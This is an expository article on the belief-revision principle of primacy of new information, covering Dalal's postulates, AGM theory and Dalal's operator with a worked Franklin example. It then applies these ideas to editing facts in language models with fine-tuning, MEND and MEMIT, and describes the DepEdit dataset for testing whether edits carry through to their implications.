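# The primacy of new information: a belief-revision principle applied to editing facts in language models

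## What is the primacy of new information, and where does it come from?

The primacy of new information is a principle of belief revision, the field that studies how a person or a computer program should change beliefs when new information arrives. The principle requires the revised beliefs to include the new statement, whatever the earlier beliefs were. Suppose a knowledge base (a store of statements that a program can query) lists Franklin as a New Yorker, and the new statement is that he is from London. The revised knowledge base must include the new statement and drop anything that contradicts it.

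The computer scientist Mukesh Dalal introduced the principle under this name in 1988. Logicians had already included the same requirement, called success, in the standard theory of belief revision. Li, Arous and colleagues (2023) brought the principle to language models in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models*, which proposed judging changes to single facts in a trained model by standards developed for knowledge bases.

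### Beliefs, entailment and the three operations

Belief revision represents a belief by a sentence in a formal language, and a whole body of beliefs by a set of such sentences. Li and colleagues use a small example on which one can try out the basic definitions:

- Franklin is from New York.
- New York is in the USA.
- London is in the UK.
- If a person is from a city, and the city is in a country, then the person is from that country.

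The first three lines are stated facts, meaning somebody supplied them directly. The fourth is an if-then rule. Nobody supplied "Franklin is from the USA", but it follows from the first two facts and the rule, so it is a derived fact.

The technical word for this kind of following is entailment. In logic, an interpretation assigns true or false to every basic sentence, and an interpretation that makes a sentence true is called a model of it (this use of "model" has nothing to do with language models). *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) gives the usual definition, which is that one sentence entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. The same definition applies to sets of sentences. In the example, the four lines entail "Franklin is from the USA" because no interpretation makes all four true and that sentence false.

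AGM theory, the standard theory of belief revision, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a body of beliefs as a belief set, which contains everything it entails. Formally, a set K is a belief set if K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all consequences of K. A belief set built from the four lines therefore gives the same status to "Franklin is from the USA" and "Franklin is from New York", and it contains infinitely many other sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes this as a useful but unrealistic idealization, since it treats every believer as a perfect reasoner. The philosopher Isaac Levi answered that a belief set holds what someone is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes. Other theories start from a belief base, which lists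 only the explicitly stated beliefs.

The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) sets out AGM theory's three operations on a belief set. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). This works as long as p is consistent with K. But suppose the example also has a rule that nobody is from two cities. Expanding by "Franklin is from London" then produces a contradiction. In classical logic a contradictory set entails every sentence, so the belief set grows to include the whole language and becomes useless.

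Contraction, K ÷ p, removes the sentence p from K. Deleting p alone is often not enough, because other sentences in K may entail it. To stop believing that Franklin is from the USA, a person must also give up at least one of the beliefs that entail it: that Franklin is from New York, that New York is in the USA, or the rule that connects the two.

Revision, K ∗ p, adds a sentence and removes as much as consistency requires. AGM theory defines it from contraction (÷) and expansion (+) by the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p is the negation of p. To revise by "Franklin is from London", one first contracts by "Franklin is not from London", which the old belief set entails because it contains "Franklin is from New York" and the rule about two cities. Then one adds the new sentence and everything that follows from it and the remaining beliefs. If the contraction kept London's location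 and the rule about countries, this step also adds "Franklin is from the UK".

### The principle

Dalal's own formulation is short. Let ψ be the old knowledge, μ the new information and ψ∘μ the revised knowledge. In Dalal's *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (1988) the requirement is

ψ∘μ ⊨ μ

where ⊨ stands for entailment. In terms of models, every state of the world that the revised knowledge still allows is one in which μ is true. The requirement is the fourth in a list of six:

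1. Adequacy of representation: the revised knowledge has the same form as the old, so that the same operations work on both.
2. Irrelevance of syntax: the result depends on what the old knowledge and the new information mean, and not on their wording.
3. Maintenance of consistency: if the old knowledge and the new information are each free of contradiction, so is the result.
4. Primacy of new information: the result conforms to the new information.
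5. Persistence of prior knowledge: as much of the old knowledge as possible survives, which calls for some form of minimal change.
6. Fairness: where several results would satisfy the other principles, the method does not pick one of them arbitrarily.

Dalal did not claim that these were best for every application, only that they spelled out an intuitive notion of revision.

The AGM counterpart of the fourth principle is the success postulate, p ∈ K ∗ p, which requires the revised belief set to contain the new sentence. Levi's formula guarantees this, because its last step adds p. Dalal's version requires only that the revised beliefs entail the new sentence, but the two requirements are equivalent for a belief set, since it contains whatever it entails. They are not equivalent for a list of stated sentences, which can entail a sentence without containing it. Katsuno and Mendelzon later restated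 the AGM postulates for the case in which a single propositional sentence φ represents all the beliefs, and their first postulate, φ∘α ⊨ α, is Dalal's formula in different notation.

None of these formulas has an exception clause. Almeida and Casals paraphrase success as the demand that the new belief be added "unless it leads to a contradiction", but their formula, α ∈ K ∗ α, has no such condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that revising by a self-contradictory sentence therefore yields a belief set containing every sentence of the language. Falakh and colleagues make the order of priority explicit. Success comes first, consistency comes second and holds unless success rules it out, and minimal change protects the prior beliefs only as far as the other two allow.

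Dalal writes that primacy "implies a complete reliance on the truth of the new information". The condition ψ∘μ ⊨ μ doesn't compare the evidence for μ with the evidence for ψ, so someone must decide that μ is true before the operation starts. The operation only determines what else to believe. Falakh and colleagues describe the same setting, in which the new information is correct beyond doubt while the old beliefs may be wrong or out of date.

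Other writers assume only that the new information is more reliable than the current beliefs, not that it is true. *Dynamics of Belief* (2015) justifies the principle this way, calling it the "primacy of update", and *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* likewise describes an agent correcting a weakly held theory with a more reliable piece of information. Even under this weaker assumption, the rule treats a source only slightly better than the old beliefs exactly as it treats an infallible one. This is one reason success is the most contested of the basic AGM postulates for revision.

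### From database updates to hybrid knowledge bases

Belief revision became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, growing out of work in computer science and philosophy. Computer scientists had needed procedures for updating databases since the first databases were built. In 1979 Doyle introduced truth maintenance systems, programs that record which beliefs support which others and recompute the status of each belief when its support changes. By 1980 Doyle and London had compiled a selected bibliography of about 250 papers. In 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among the contents of a database, and Borgida, Winslett and others proposed further models within a few years.

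*Logics for belief base updating* recalls early approaches that systematically rejected new information when it conflicted with the database, and calls this clearly unsatisfactory. A database that works this way can never correct an error or record that something has changed.

The philosophical line of work included Levi's studies in the 1970s. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked together on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences, before the three wrote the 1985 paper. Dalal's paper then connected the two lines of work. It started from Levesque's account of a knowledge base, which has two operations, Tell and Ask. Tell can only add information that is consistent with what is already there, so Dalal added a third operation, Revise, and proposed a method for it that changes as few truth values as possible. Dalal also proved that this method satisfies Gärdenfors's postulates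 for revision, including success, so the principle is somewhat older than the name "primacy of new information".

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which brings a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. Raising Joe's salary by 5% is an update, since the old figure was right until then. They argued that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updates, but they kept the requirement that the new fact must follow from the result, which is also the first of their postulates for update.

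The principle became an acceptance test for new methods. A hybrid knowledge base combines an ontology, which classifies things and holds facts about them, with rules that can draw conclusions from missing information (for example, that an importer is admissible unless there is reason to think the importer is a suspect). Slota and Leite (2010), in *Towards Closed World Reasoning in Dynamic Open Worlds (Extended Version)*, proposed the first update operator for such knowledge bases. They listed Dalal's principle among its desirable properties, meaning that every model resulting from an update by a set of facts is a model of those facts. That operator could change only facts about individuals. Slota, Leite and Swift (2011), in *Splitting and Updating Hybrid Knowledge Bases (Extended Version)*, let both the ontology and the rules change, for a large class of cases, and checked the principle again.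 Their worked example is a customs service that assesses imported cargo.

Dalal's formula, ψ∘μ ⊨ μ, does not always carry over to rule programs, because whether it holds depends on how entailment is defined. A rule program usually gets its meaning from its stable models, roughly the sets of basic sentences that the program itself justifies. Slota and Leite (2017), in *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates*, point out that entailment is hard to define in terms of stable models. Suppose the old program consists of the single fact q, and the update consists of the single fact p. The update alone has one stable model, in which only p is true. The updated program also has one, in which p and q are both true. The update has succeeded, but the stable model of the result is not a stable model of the update, so the formula fails if ⊨ means "every stable model of the first is a stable model of the second".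 Slota and Leite leave that notion of entailment undefined and work with others.

### Facts and edits in a language model

A language model provides no such notion. It is a neural network trained on a large body of text to continue text, and whatever it has learned about Franklin is stored in numerical weights, mixed with everything else. Li and colleagues stress that these models do not explicitly represent how one piece of knowledge depends on another, so nobody can tell in advance what else a change will affect.

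Researchers therefore identify a model's facts from its answers to questions. In the mainstream setting, which *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Franklin, City, New York). The subject and relation form a question, "Which city was Franklin from?", and the object is the answer. For practical purposes, the model holds the fact if it gives that answer.

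Model editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact and keeps its other answers. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) represents an edit as replacing the old object with a new one, which turns (s, r, o) into (s, r, o′). There are three main families of methods. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new fact. Meta-learning methods such as MEND use a separately trained editor to compute the weight changes. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the part of the network that seems to store the fact, then alter the fact there.

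Two measures recur in nearly all of this work. Edit success is the share of edited facts that the model then states when someone asks directly. With F for the original model, F′ for the edited one and D for the set of edits, *MindBridge* (2025) gives it (under the name of reliability) as

edit success = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[F′(s, r) = o′]

where the sum runs over the edits in D and 1[…] is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Over a set U of unrelated facts it is

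locality = (1/|U|) · Σ 1[F′(s, r) = F(s, r)]

Locality compares the edited model's answer with its old answer, not with the truth, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts in favour of locality. Definitions vary a little. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the new object becomes the most probable output, and defines locality as the probability of the original output staying the same. This locality standard is stricter than requiring an unchanged answer, because a probability can shift a good deal before the answer changes. Most evaluations add a third measure, generality, which is whether the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded.

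*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that model editing shares the goals of belief revision and therefore inherits the older field's difficulties. Edit success corresponds to the success postulate, and locality to minimal change.

In the Franklin example, the edit replaces (Franklin, City, New York) with (Franklin, City, London). Because it swaps one object for the other, it needs no separate rule that nobody is from two cities. New York is still in the USA and London in the UK, and the answer to an unrelated question in the same example, who Demi Moore's child was, should still be Rumer Willis. The full entry in Li and colleagues' dataset concerns Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was not from London, but this does not matter for the test, because the new fact counts as true by the experimenter's stipulation. This is a very pure form of Dalal's complete reliance.

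The edit should also change Franklin's country from the USA to the UK, by the rule about countries. A belief set that contains the new fact, London's location and the rule automatically contains the conclusion that Franklin was from the UK. But a language model can state that Franklin was from London, leave every unrelated answer unchanged, and still answer "USA" when asked for Franklin's country. It would still get perfect scores for both edit success and locality.

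## What does the principle settle, and what does it leave open?

Primacy fixes one thing: the revised knowledge must entail the new statement. The Franklin example shows how much else there is to decide. Four atoms (sentences that are true or false and have no logical parts) are enough to describe it:

- n: Franklin is from New York.
- l: Franklin is from London.
- s: Franklin is from the USA.
- k: Franklin is from the UK.

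The four atoms allow 2⁴ = 16 interpretations, also called possible worlds. We name each world by listing the atoms that are true in it. The old knowledge has a single model, {n, s}, in which Franklin is a New Yorker from the USA.

The new information, l, is true in eight of the sixteen worlds. Revised knowledge satisfies primacy if it allows only worlds from those eight, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible results. One result allows only {l, k}, where Franklin is from London and the UK, and another allows only {l, s}, where he is from London and the USA. Even a contradiction satisfies primacy, because it allows no worlds and so entails everything, including l.

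Maintenance of consistency, another of Dalal's principles, excludes the contradiction. Dalal proved that every acceptable revision has the form σ ∧ μ, where μ is the new information and σ is something the old knowledge entails. Such a revision keeps all of the new information and adds nothing from outside the old and new information, so acceptable methods differ only in how much old knowledge they retain.

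When the old and new information are compatible, both Dalal's principles and the AGM postulates require a method to keep everything and add the new statement. The method has to choose what to keep only when the two conflict. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. The old knowledge entails that Franklin is not from London, so it also entails "if he is from London, he is from the UK", "if he is from London, he is from the USA", and "if he is from London, he is not from the UK". These conditionals cannot all be kept once the method accepts that he is from London, and his new country depends on which of them are.

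Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the same difficulty with a database that holds four beliefs: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they entail that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four beliefs must be given up, and logic does not determine which. If it is the generalization about swans, someone must also decide which of its many weaker consequences to keep, such as the claim that all European swans except this one are white.

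### Dalal's operator

Dalal's answer is to stay as close to the old knowledge as the new information permits, and to measure closeness by counting atoms. The smallest possible change to a world is to flip the truth value of one atom. If the new information μ contradicts the old knowledge ψ, the method works as follows:

1. Take every model of ψ and add all the worlds that differ from one of them in a single atom. The enlarged set of worlds corresponds to a weaker body of knowledge, G(ψ).
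2. Check whether μ is true in any of these worlds. If it is, stop.
3. If not, relax again, which allows worlds two flips away, then three, and so on.
4. When the relaxed knowledge is consistent with μ, conjoin the two.

In symbols, ψ∘μ = Gᵏ(ψ) ∧ μ, where k is the smallest number of relaxations that makes ψ consistent with μ. (This k is a number, not the atom for the UK.) The procedure always stops if μ is not a contradiction, because with n atoms, n flips can reach every world.

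Dalal's example has two atoms, a and b. The old knowledge is a and not-b, and the new information is b. The only model of the old knowledge is {a}, the world in which a is true and b is false. Flipping one atom adds two worlds, {a, b} and the world in which both atoms are false. Of these three worlds, only {a, b} makes b true, so the result is a and b. The revision keeps the belief in a because the new information is unrelated to it.

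Rewriting formulas gives the same result without listing any worlds. Replacing b in "a and not-b" with true gives a contradiction, and replacing it with false gives a. Joining the two with "or" leaves a, which is the old knowledge with everything about b forgotten. Adding b gives "a and b". Strictly, the relaxation should do this for every atom and join all the results with "or", but Dalal showed that it is enough to treat the atoms on which the old and new information conflict.

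### Franklin with and without protected rules

For Franklin, the operator revises {n, s} by l. One flip gives four new worlds: {n}, {s}, {n, s, k} and {n, l, s}. Only the last makes l true, so it is the result. Franklin is now from both New York and London, and he is still from the USA but not from the UK. The revision satisfies primacy, is consistent, and makes the smallest possible change.

The old knowledge already entails the rules about cities and countries, because all of them are true in its single model, {n, s}. Stating them explicitly would therefore leave it with the same model. Dalal's operator depends only on the models, so it would still give the result in which Franklin has two cities and a Londoner is not from the UK.

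To get the expected answer, we have to protect the rules, which means requiring them to hold after the revision. Dalal mentions such formulas in a footnote and compares them to integrity constraints, the conditions that every state of a database has to meet. We can protect the four rules here by revising by l and the rules together. The rules are that n implies s, l implies k, nobody is from two cities, and nobody is from two countries. The table lists all eight worlds in which Franklin is from London.

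| World | Flips from {n, s} | Rules that fail there |
|---|---|---|
| {n, l, s} | 1 | l implies k; one city |
| {l, s} | 2 | l implies k |
| {n, l} | 2 | n implies s; l implies k; one city |
| {n, l, s, k} | 2 | one city; one country |
| {l} | 3 | l implies k |
| {l, s, k} | 3 | one country |
| {n, l, k} | 3 | n implies s; one city |
| {l, k} | 4 | none |

The only world that satisfies every rule is {l, k}, which takes four flips to reach. In it, Franklin is from London and the UK, and no longer from New York or the USA. This is the answer one would want from an edited language model, but minimal change alone would rank it last, because it is the farthest of the eight London worlds from the old knowledge.

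Protecting only some of the rules can change the answer. If only the one-city rule is protected, the closest world is {l, s}, where Franklin's city has changed to London but his country is still the USA. Protecting "l implies k" as well adds the UK but doesn't remove the USA, because {l, s, k} is one flip closer than {l, k}. Removing the USA requires protecting the one-country rule too. The rule that New Yorkers are from the USA doesn't affect the result, since the other three already exclude every world but {l, k}.

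Primacy guarantees only the new fact, l. The conclusion that Franklin is from the UK follows from l together with the protected rules. When Li and colleagues ask that an edit respect the logical constraints between facts, they are in effect asking for primacy plus a set of protected rules, which someone has to specify. Protected rules can also conflict with primacy. If the new information were that Franklin is from both cities, no consistent result could include it and keep the one-city rule.

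### Throwing everything away

Full meet revision also satisfies primacy, but it is the opposite extreme from Dalal's operator. If the new information conflicts with the old, it discards all the old knowledge and keeps only the new statement and its consequences. Dalal calls it admittedly trivial, yet it satisfies the same postulates as Dalal's operator. Nebel (1996), in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, calls it "fully rational", in the sense that it meets every AGM postulate, and also "clearly unreasonable".

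Without protected rules, full meet revision by l leaves open all eight worlds in which Franklin is from London. The revised beliefs no longer determine his country or whether he is also from New York. With the four rules protected, full meet revision gives {l, k}, as Dalal's operator does. The two methods agree here because reaching {l, k} requires flipping all four atoms. Mattei, Facchini and Antonucci (2022) point out in *Belief Revision in Sentential Decision Diagrams* that once the relaxation has reached every atom, none of the old knowledge is left to add.

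Dalal's operator and full meet revision give different results once we add a fifth atom, r, which stands for "Demi Moore's child was Rumer Willis" and is true in the old knowledge. Dalal's operator still needs four flips, none of which involves r, so it keeps r, while full meet revision loses it. Both methods would score perfectly on a test that covered only Franklin's city and country, so editing researchers have good reason to measure locality separately. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* also finds Dalal's operator (2015) more parsimonious, since it takes in the new information while keeping as many previous beliefs as possible.

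The postulates meant to express minimal change do not exclude full meet revision. They require a method to keep all the old beliefs when there is no conflict, but *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* notes that they do not seem to enforce keeping as many as possible when there is one. Requiring the largest possible set of surviving beliefs does not work either. Gärdenfors describes "maxichoice" contraction, which removes a belief by keeping one of the largest subsets of the old belief set that do not entail it. Revising this way produces a belief set that contains either each sentence in the language or its negation. After learning that Franklin was from London, a person who had no idea whether it was raining in Lima would be certain that it was or certain that it was not. Dalal objects that the choice of subset in maxichoice contraction can be arbitrary, which violates fairness.

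### Why an ordering is needed

AGM theory's postulates describe a family of acceptable revisions and were never meant to single out one as correct. Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic alone to do so. To choose one, a method also needs information about which beliefs are more worth keeping.

One way to supply it is to rank possible worlds by plausibility. Worlds where the old beliefs are all true come first, and the others may follow in any order, with ties allowed. Revising by p selects the most plausible worlds where p is true. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that, for a language with finitely many atoms, a revision method satisfies all eight AGM postulates exactly when it works this way for some ranking. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) restates the theorem and uses both of the operators above as examples. Dalal's operator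 ranks worlds by their number of flips from the nearest world in the first rank. Full meet revision puts all worlds outside the first rank in a single second rank.

The theorem shows that the AGM postulates determine little about Franklin. A ranking may put any non-empty set of London worlds directly after {n, s}, and revising by l then yields that set. The postulates therefore exclude only the contradiction from the 256 results that satisfy primacy. They do constrain how different revisions relate to each other, because the same ranking must determine the result for every possible new sentence.

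The other common approach is to order the beliefs themselves by what Gärdenfors calls epistemic entrenchment. When beliefs must be given up, the least entrenched go first. Revising by l means keeping every old belief that is more entrenched than "Franklin is not from London", and then adding l. If the rules about cities and countries are all more entrenched than that sentence, the belief that Franklin is from New York cannot also be more entrenched, because together with the one-city rule it entails that he is not from London. So that belief goes, and "Franklin is from the USA" goes for a similar reason. The rules remain, and with l they entail that he is from the UK.

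The answer is the same as with protected rules, except that entrenchment is a matter of degree. Revision can remove an entrenched rule if the new information contradicts it, but never a protected one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reason for ranking laws above single facts is that laws explain more. That reason works for the Franklin example but seems wrong for the swan, so a general preference for laws over facts is at best a default. Someone who had just looked at a black Swedish swan would probably give up the claim that all European swans are white before doubting that the bird was a swan.

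Counting flipped atoms avoids the need to supply an ordering, but it is also a substantive choice. Dalal discusses finding faults in a device, where one explanation is that component b is faulty and another is that c, d and e are. Dalal's method reports only the first, because it involves fewer faults. Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis reports both, since neither set of faults contains the other. Ken Satoh's revision operator also compares changes by whether one set of flipped atoms contains another. Both are reasonable readings of "minimal", and the primacy principle doesn't favour either.

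### What revision costs

Adding μ to a list of sentences satisfies primacy with almost no work. The harder part is keeping the result consistent and the change small. Each step of Dalal's method requires a check that the relaxed knowledge is consistent with the new information. For propositional logic, this check is NP-complete. A proposed model is easy to verify, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case.

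Better measures of distance will not remove this obstacle. Nebel shows that revision is at least as hard as checking consistency for any method that satisfies the relevant postulates. We can revise any formula φ by a trivially true sentence and ask whether the result still entails φ. If φ is consistent, the revision must preserve it. If φ is a contradiction, the result cannot entail φ, because the postulates require the result to be consistent. Answering the question therefore also determines whether φ is consistent.

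Dalal's operator is somewhat harder than a single check, because it also has to find the smallest number of flips. Binary search can find this number using a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of atoms. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) shows that the problem stays at this level of difficulty (the class Θ₂P) even if every formula is a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals (atoms or their negations), at most one of them positive. All the Franklin rules have this form. For instance, "l implies k" is the clause "not l or k". The problem is easy with four atoms, but it can be hard for a large knowledge base made entirely of such rules.

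Writing out the relaxed knowledge can also take a lot of space. Mattei and colleagues show that allowing ℓ flips among n atoms produces a disjunction of n!/(ℓ!(n−ℓ)!) · 2ℓ formulas, if the last factor is read as 2 to the power ℓ. For 100 atoms and five flips, that is about 2.4 billion formulas. They reduce the computation by first compiling the knowledge into a sentential decision diagram, a kind of logic circuit that can be checked for consistency in time proportional to its size. Their general algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case.

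An explicit ordering can make the computation easier, although the ordering may itself be too large to store. Four atoms yield 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sentences with different meanings, and a full entrenchment ordering has to rank them all. Nebel's more practical alternative ranks only the stated sentences, in a strict order of importance, but somebody has to put them in the right order. The program accepts the new information, goes down the list, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with what it has kept so far. If the four rules are at the top of Franklin's list, the program keeps them, rejects "from New York" and "from the USA", and concludes that Franklin is from the UK. For Horn formulas, whose clauses have at most one positive literal, the time this takes grows only with the square of the input's size.

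## How was the principle applied to language models, and what did the first test find?

Li and colleagues turned three of Dalal's six principles into two tests for edited language models. The first test, specificity, combines irrelevance of syntax and persistence of prior knowledge. It requires an edit to carry over to rewordings of the edited question and leave other answers unchanged. The second test, implication awareness, is based on primacy of new information. It requires an edited model to give the answers that follow from the new fact by if-then rules.

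Li and colleagues open with the example of a knowledge base that lists Steve Jobs as the chief executive of Apple. If someone replaces Jobs with Tim Cook, Tesla's chief executive should stay the same, and Cook's employer should change from IBM to Apple. Earlier evaluations of model editing had mostly covered specificity, and Li and colleagues believed they were the first to judge language models by Dalal's principles.

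### Does primacy require the implications?

Read literally, Dalal's formula, ψ∘μ ⊨ μ, requires only that the revised knowledge entail the new statement. The closest check for a language model is edit success, which is whether the model outputs the new fact when prompted. Li and colleagues measure this but count it under specificity. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, explains the AGM success postulate in the same narrow way, as meaning that the agent believes the new formula after the revision.

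AGM theory has separate postulates for the new information and for logical consequences. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), success, α ∈ K ∗ α, requires the revised belief set to contain the new information, and closure, K ∗ α = Cn(K ∗ α), requires it to contain everything that follows logically from its contents. Neither postulate implies the other. A list containing only "Franklin is from London" satisfies success but leaves out the sentence's consequences, while a belief set that ignores the new information can still satisfy closure.

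The two together still do not yield "Franklin is from the UK", because that conclusion also requires the revision to keep the old rules. Persistence is the principle in Dalal's list that covers keeping old beliefs, and Li and colleagues assign it to specificity.

There is still a good case for their broader reading. Entailment is transitive, so revised knowledge that entails μ also entails everything μ entails. If we count the protected rules as part of the new information, as in the Franklin calculation above, the new information becomes "l, and l implies k", and primacy alone guarantees k. This suits the experiment, in which the researchers give the model a set of facts and a rule at the outset and assume that a controllable knowledge base should follow whatever rules its user supplies.

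Another argument starts from their explanation of primacy, that new information takes priority over what the knowledge base already holds. A model that places Franklin in London but still answers "USA" when asked for his country has kept an old conclusion that conflicts with the new fact and the rules, so it has given the old information priority.

Dalal also had little reason to separate stating a fact from drawing its consequences, because a knowledge base in that framework answers yes to any query that its contents entail. A language model may state an edited fact without drawing its consequences, so a test that checks only the edited sentence covers less than Dalal's formula guaranteed for a knowledge base.

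Implication awareness is therefore best understood as primacy combined with closure and a protected rule. It is reasonable to want this combination from an edited model, but a failure could have several causes. If a model answers "USA", the edit may not have taken effect, the model may have lost the fact that London is in the UK, or it may hold both facts but fail to combine them.

### How the editors change a model

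Li and colleagues tested three editors: fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT. All three change the weights of a transformer, the standard kind of language model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of weight matrices, called an MLP, that processes each token's vector separately.

**Fine-tuning** on a question x and the desired answer y reduces the loss −log p(y | x), which is small when the model gives y a high probability. Each training step uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, to move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For BART, one of their two models, Li and colleagues aimed for a loss below 10⁻⁷, at which the model is almost certain of the new answer. This loss does not depend on the model's answer to any other question.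 In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) note that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the model may not give the new answer when the question is reworded, and its answers to unrelated questions may change.

**MEND**, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in that paper, starts from the same gradient but passes it through a small trained network before applying it. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, far too many for a small network to take as input. For a single token, however, the gradient is the product δuᵀ of two vectors, where u is the input to the layer and δ measures how the loss responds to its output. The network therefore needs only 20,000 numbers. It turns u and δ into new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edit is

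W̃ = W − α · δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. To train the network, Mitchell and colleagues apply many practice edits and minimise

0.1 · [−log p̃(y | x′)] + KL(p(· | x_loc) ‖ p̃(· | x_loc))

Here p is the original model, p̃ the edited one, x′ a rewording of the edited question and x_loc a randomly chosen input. The KL term measures how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities on x_loc. MEND learns to apply an edit to paraphrases and to leave the model's other outputs unchanged. If an edit changes the answer to "Which city was Franklin from?", the training doesn't encourage MEND to change the answer to "Which country was Franklin from?", because the second question is not a paraphrase of the first. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) calls this a major limitation of the method.

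**MEMIT** comes from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They first looked for the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, by measuring how much the recall depends on each layer's MLP at the last token of the subject. In the model GPT-J these were layers 3 to 8. An edit then proceeds as follows:

1. Find a vector z that makes the model answer "London" when it replaces the model's own vector for "Franklin" at the last of these layers. The search uses gradient descent and several random opening texts, so that the edit does not depend on one context.
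2. At each chosen layer, record the vector that enters the MLP's output matrix at "Franklin". This vector is the key.
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces an output closer to what z requires. The layers share the change about equally. The program edits them from the lowest upward and recomputes the vectors each time, because every change affects the layers above.

The third step treats the matrix as a memory that maps keys k to values m. Meng and colleagues assume that the original matrix W₀ already fits n old pairs as closely as possible, meaning that it minimises the sum of ‖Wkᵢ − mᵢ‖². The new matrix has to fit the old pairs and u new ones together:

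W₁ = argmin_W ( Σ_old ‖Wkᵢ − mᵢ‖² + Σ_new ‖Wkᵢ − mᵢ‖² )

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Let the columns of K₁ and M₁ be the new keys and values, and let R = M₁ − W₀K₁ be the error that the old matrix makes on them. Subtracting the equation that W₀ satisfies from the one that W₁ satisfies leaves an equation for the change alone:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix C₀ summarises the old keys. Nobody has a list of them, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from a sample of text. They then multiply it by a weight λ, typically 15,000, which sets how strongly the old associations count. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* still used MEMIT as its representative locate-then-edit method in 2026.

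With a single edit, one can see what the formula does to the new fact. Write a for the number kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The edited matrix then sends the key k to

W₀k + (a / (1 + a)) · (m − W₀k)

so within one layer the output moves only part of the way from its old value to the new one. A larger λ makes a smaller, which protects the old associations better and weakens the edit.

Dalal's operator requires every result to satisfy primacy, and only then minimises the change. MEND and MEMIT instead add a term for the new fact to a term for the old knowledge, so a better fit to one can make up for a worse fit to the other. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the general goal of model editing as a weighted sum of this kind. They also found that edited models of 7 to 8 billion parameters give the new answer even when the question is negated.

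Neither objective has a term for implications. MEMIT's key for "Franklin" depends on the name and the text before it, so a question about his country may well produce a similar key, and the edit may affect the answer. But the search for z optimized only for "London" as the answer about his city, so nothing pushes the answer about his country towards "the UK".

### The DepEdit dataset and protocol

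To test implications, Li and colleagues needed facts linked by explicit rules, which existing editing datasets lacked. They started from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and searched the public knowledge base Wikidata for triangles of relations. In one triangle, Calgary is in Canada, Canada is in North America, and Calgary is in North America. Any two facts in a triangle can serve as premises and the third as the conclusion, so each triangle gives three candidate rules. The search produced about 7,000 candidates.

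Crowdworkers then judged whether each conclusion must be true, or was likely to be true, given the premises. More than 100 people took a qualification test, and the researchers chose the seven best. A rule entered the dataset only if two of them rated it as certain or likely, which left about 530 rules.

Some of these rules have exceptions. The Calgary triangle gives the rule that if a place is in a country and on a continent, the country is on that continent. Cayenne is in France and in South America, but France is not usually listed as a South American country. Li and colleagues did not require the rules to be logical truths, because they wanted to know whether a model would follow a rule a user had chosen.

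The finished dataset, DepEdit, has 159,264 question-answer pairs, 530 if-then rules and 1,106 knowledge sets. (The abstract in Li and colleagues' conference version calls it StandUp.) Each knowledge set contains:

- 24 specific facts, which have the relations that appear in the rule's premises;
- 5 unrelated facts;
- 1 if-then rule;
- 12 implications, which follow from the specific facts by the rule.

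The test has two phases. In the establish phase, an editor puts the facts of a knowledge set into the model by any method, and the researchers record the model's answers. In the update phase, they make three copies of the model and change 20 randomly chosen facts in each. They then ask about the changed facts, the unchanged ones and the implications. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected one. For facts and implications that should stay the same, the expected answer is the one the model gave after the establish phase, even if it was wrong.

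The establish phase addresses part of a problem that *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* later described. What a model should conclude from new information depends on its other beliefs, which few evaluations check. If a model has never learned that London is in the UK, its failure to place Franklin in the UK is not a failure of revision. DepEdit supplies the premises and records whether the model can state them.

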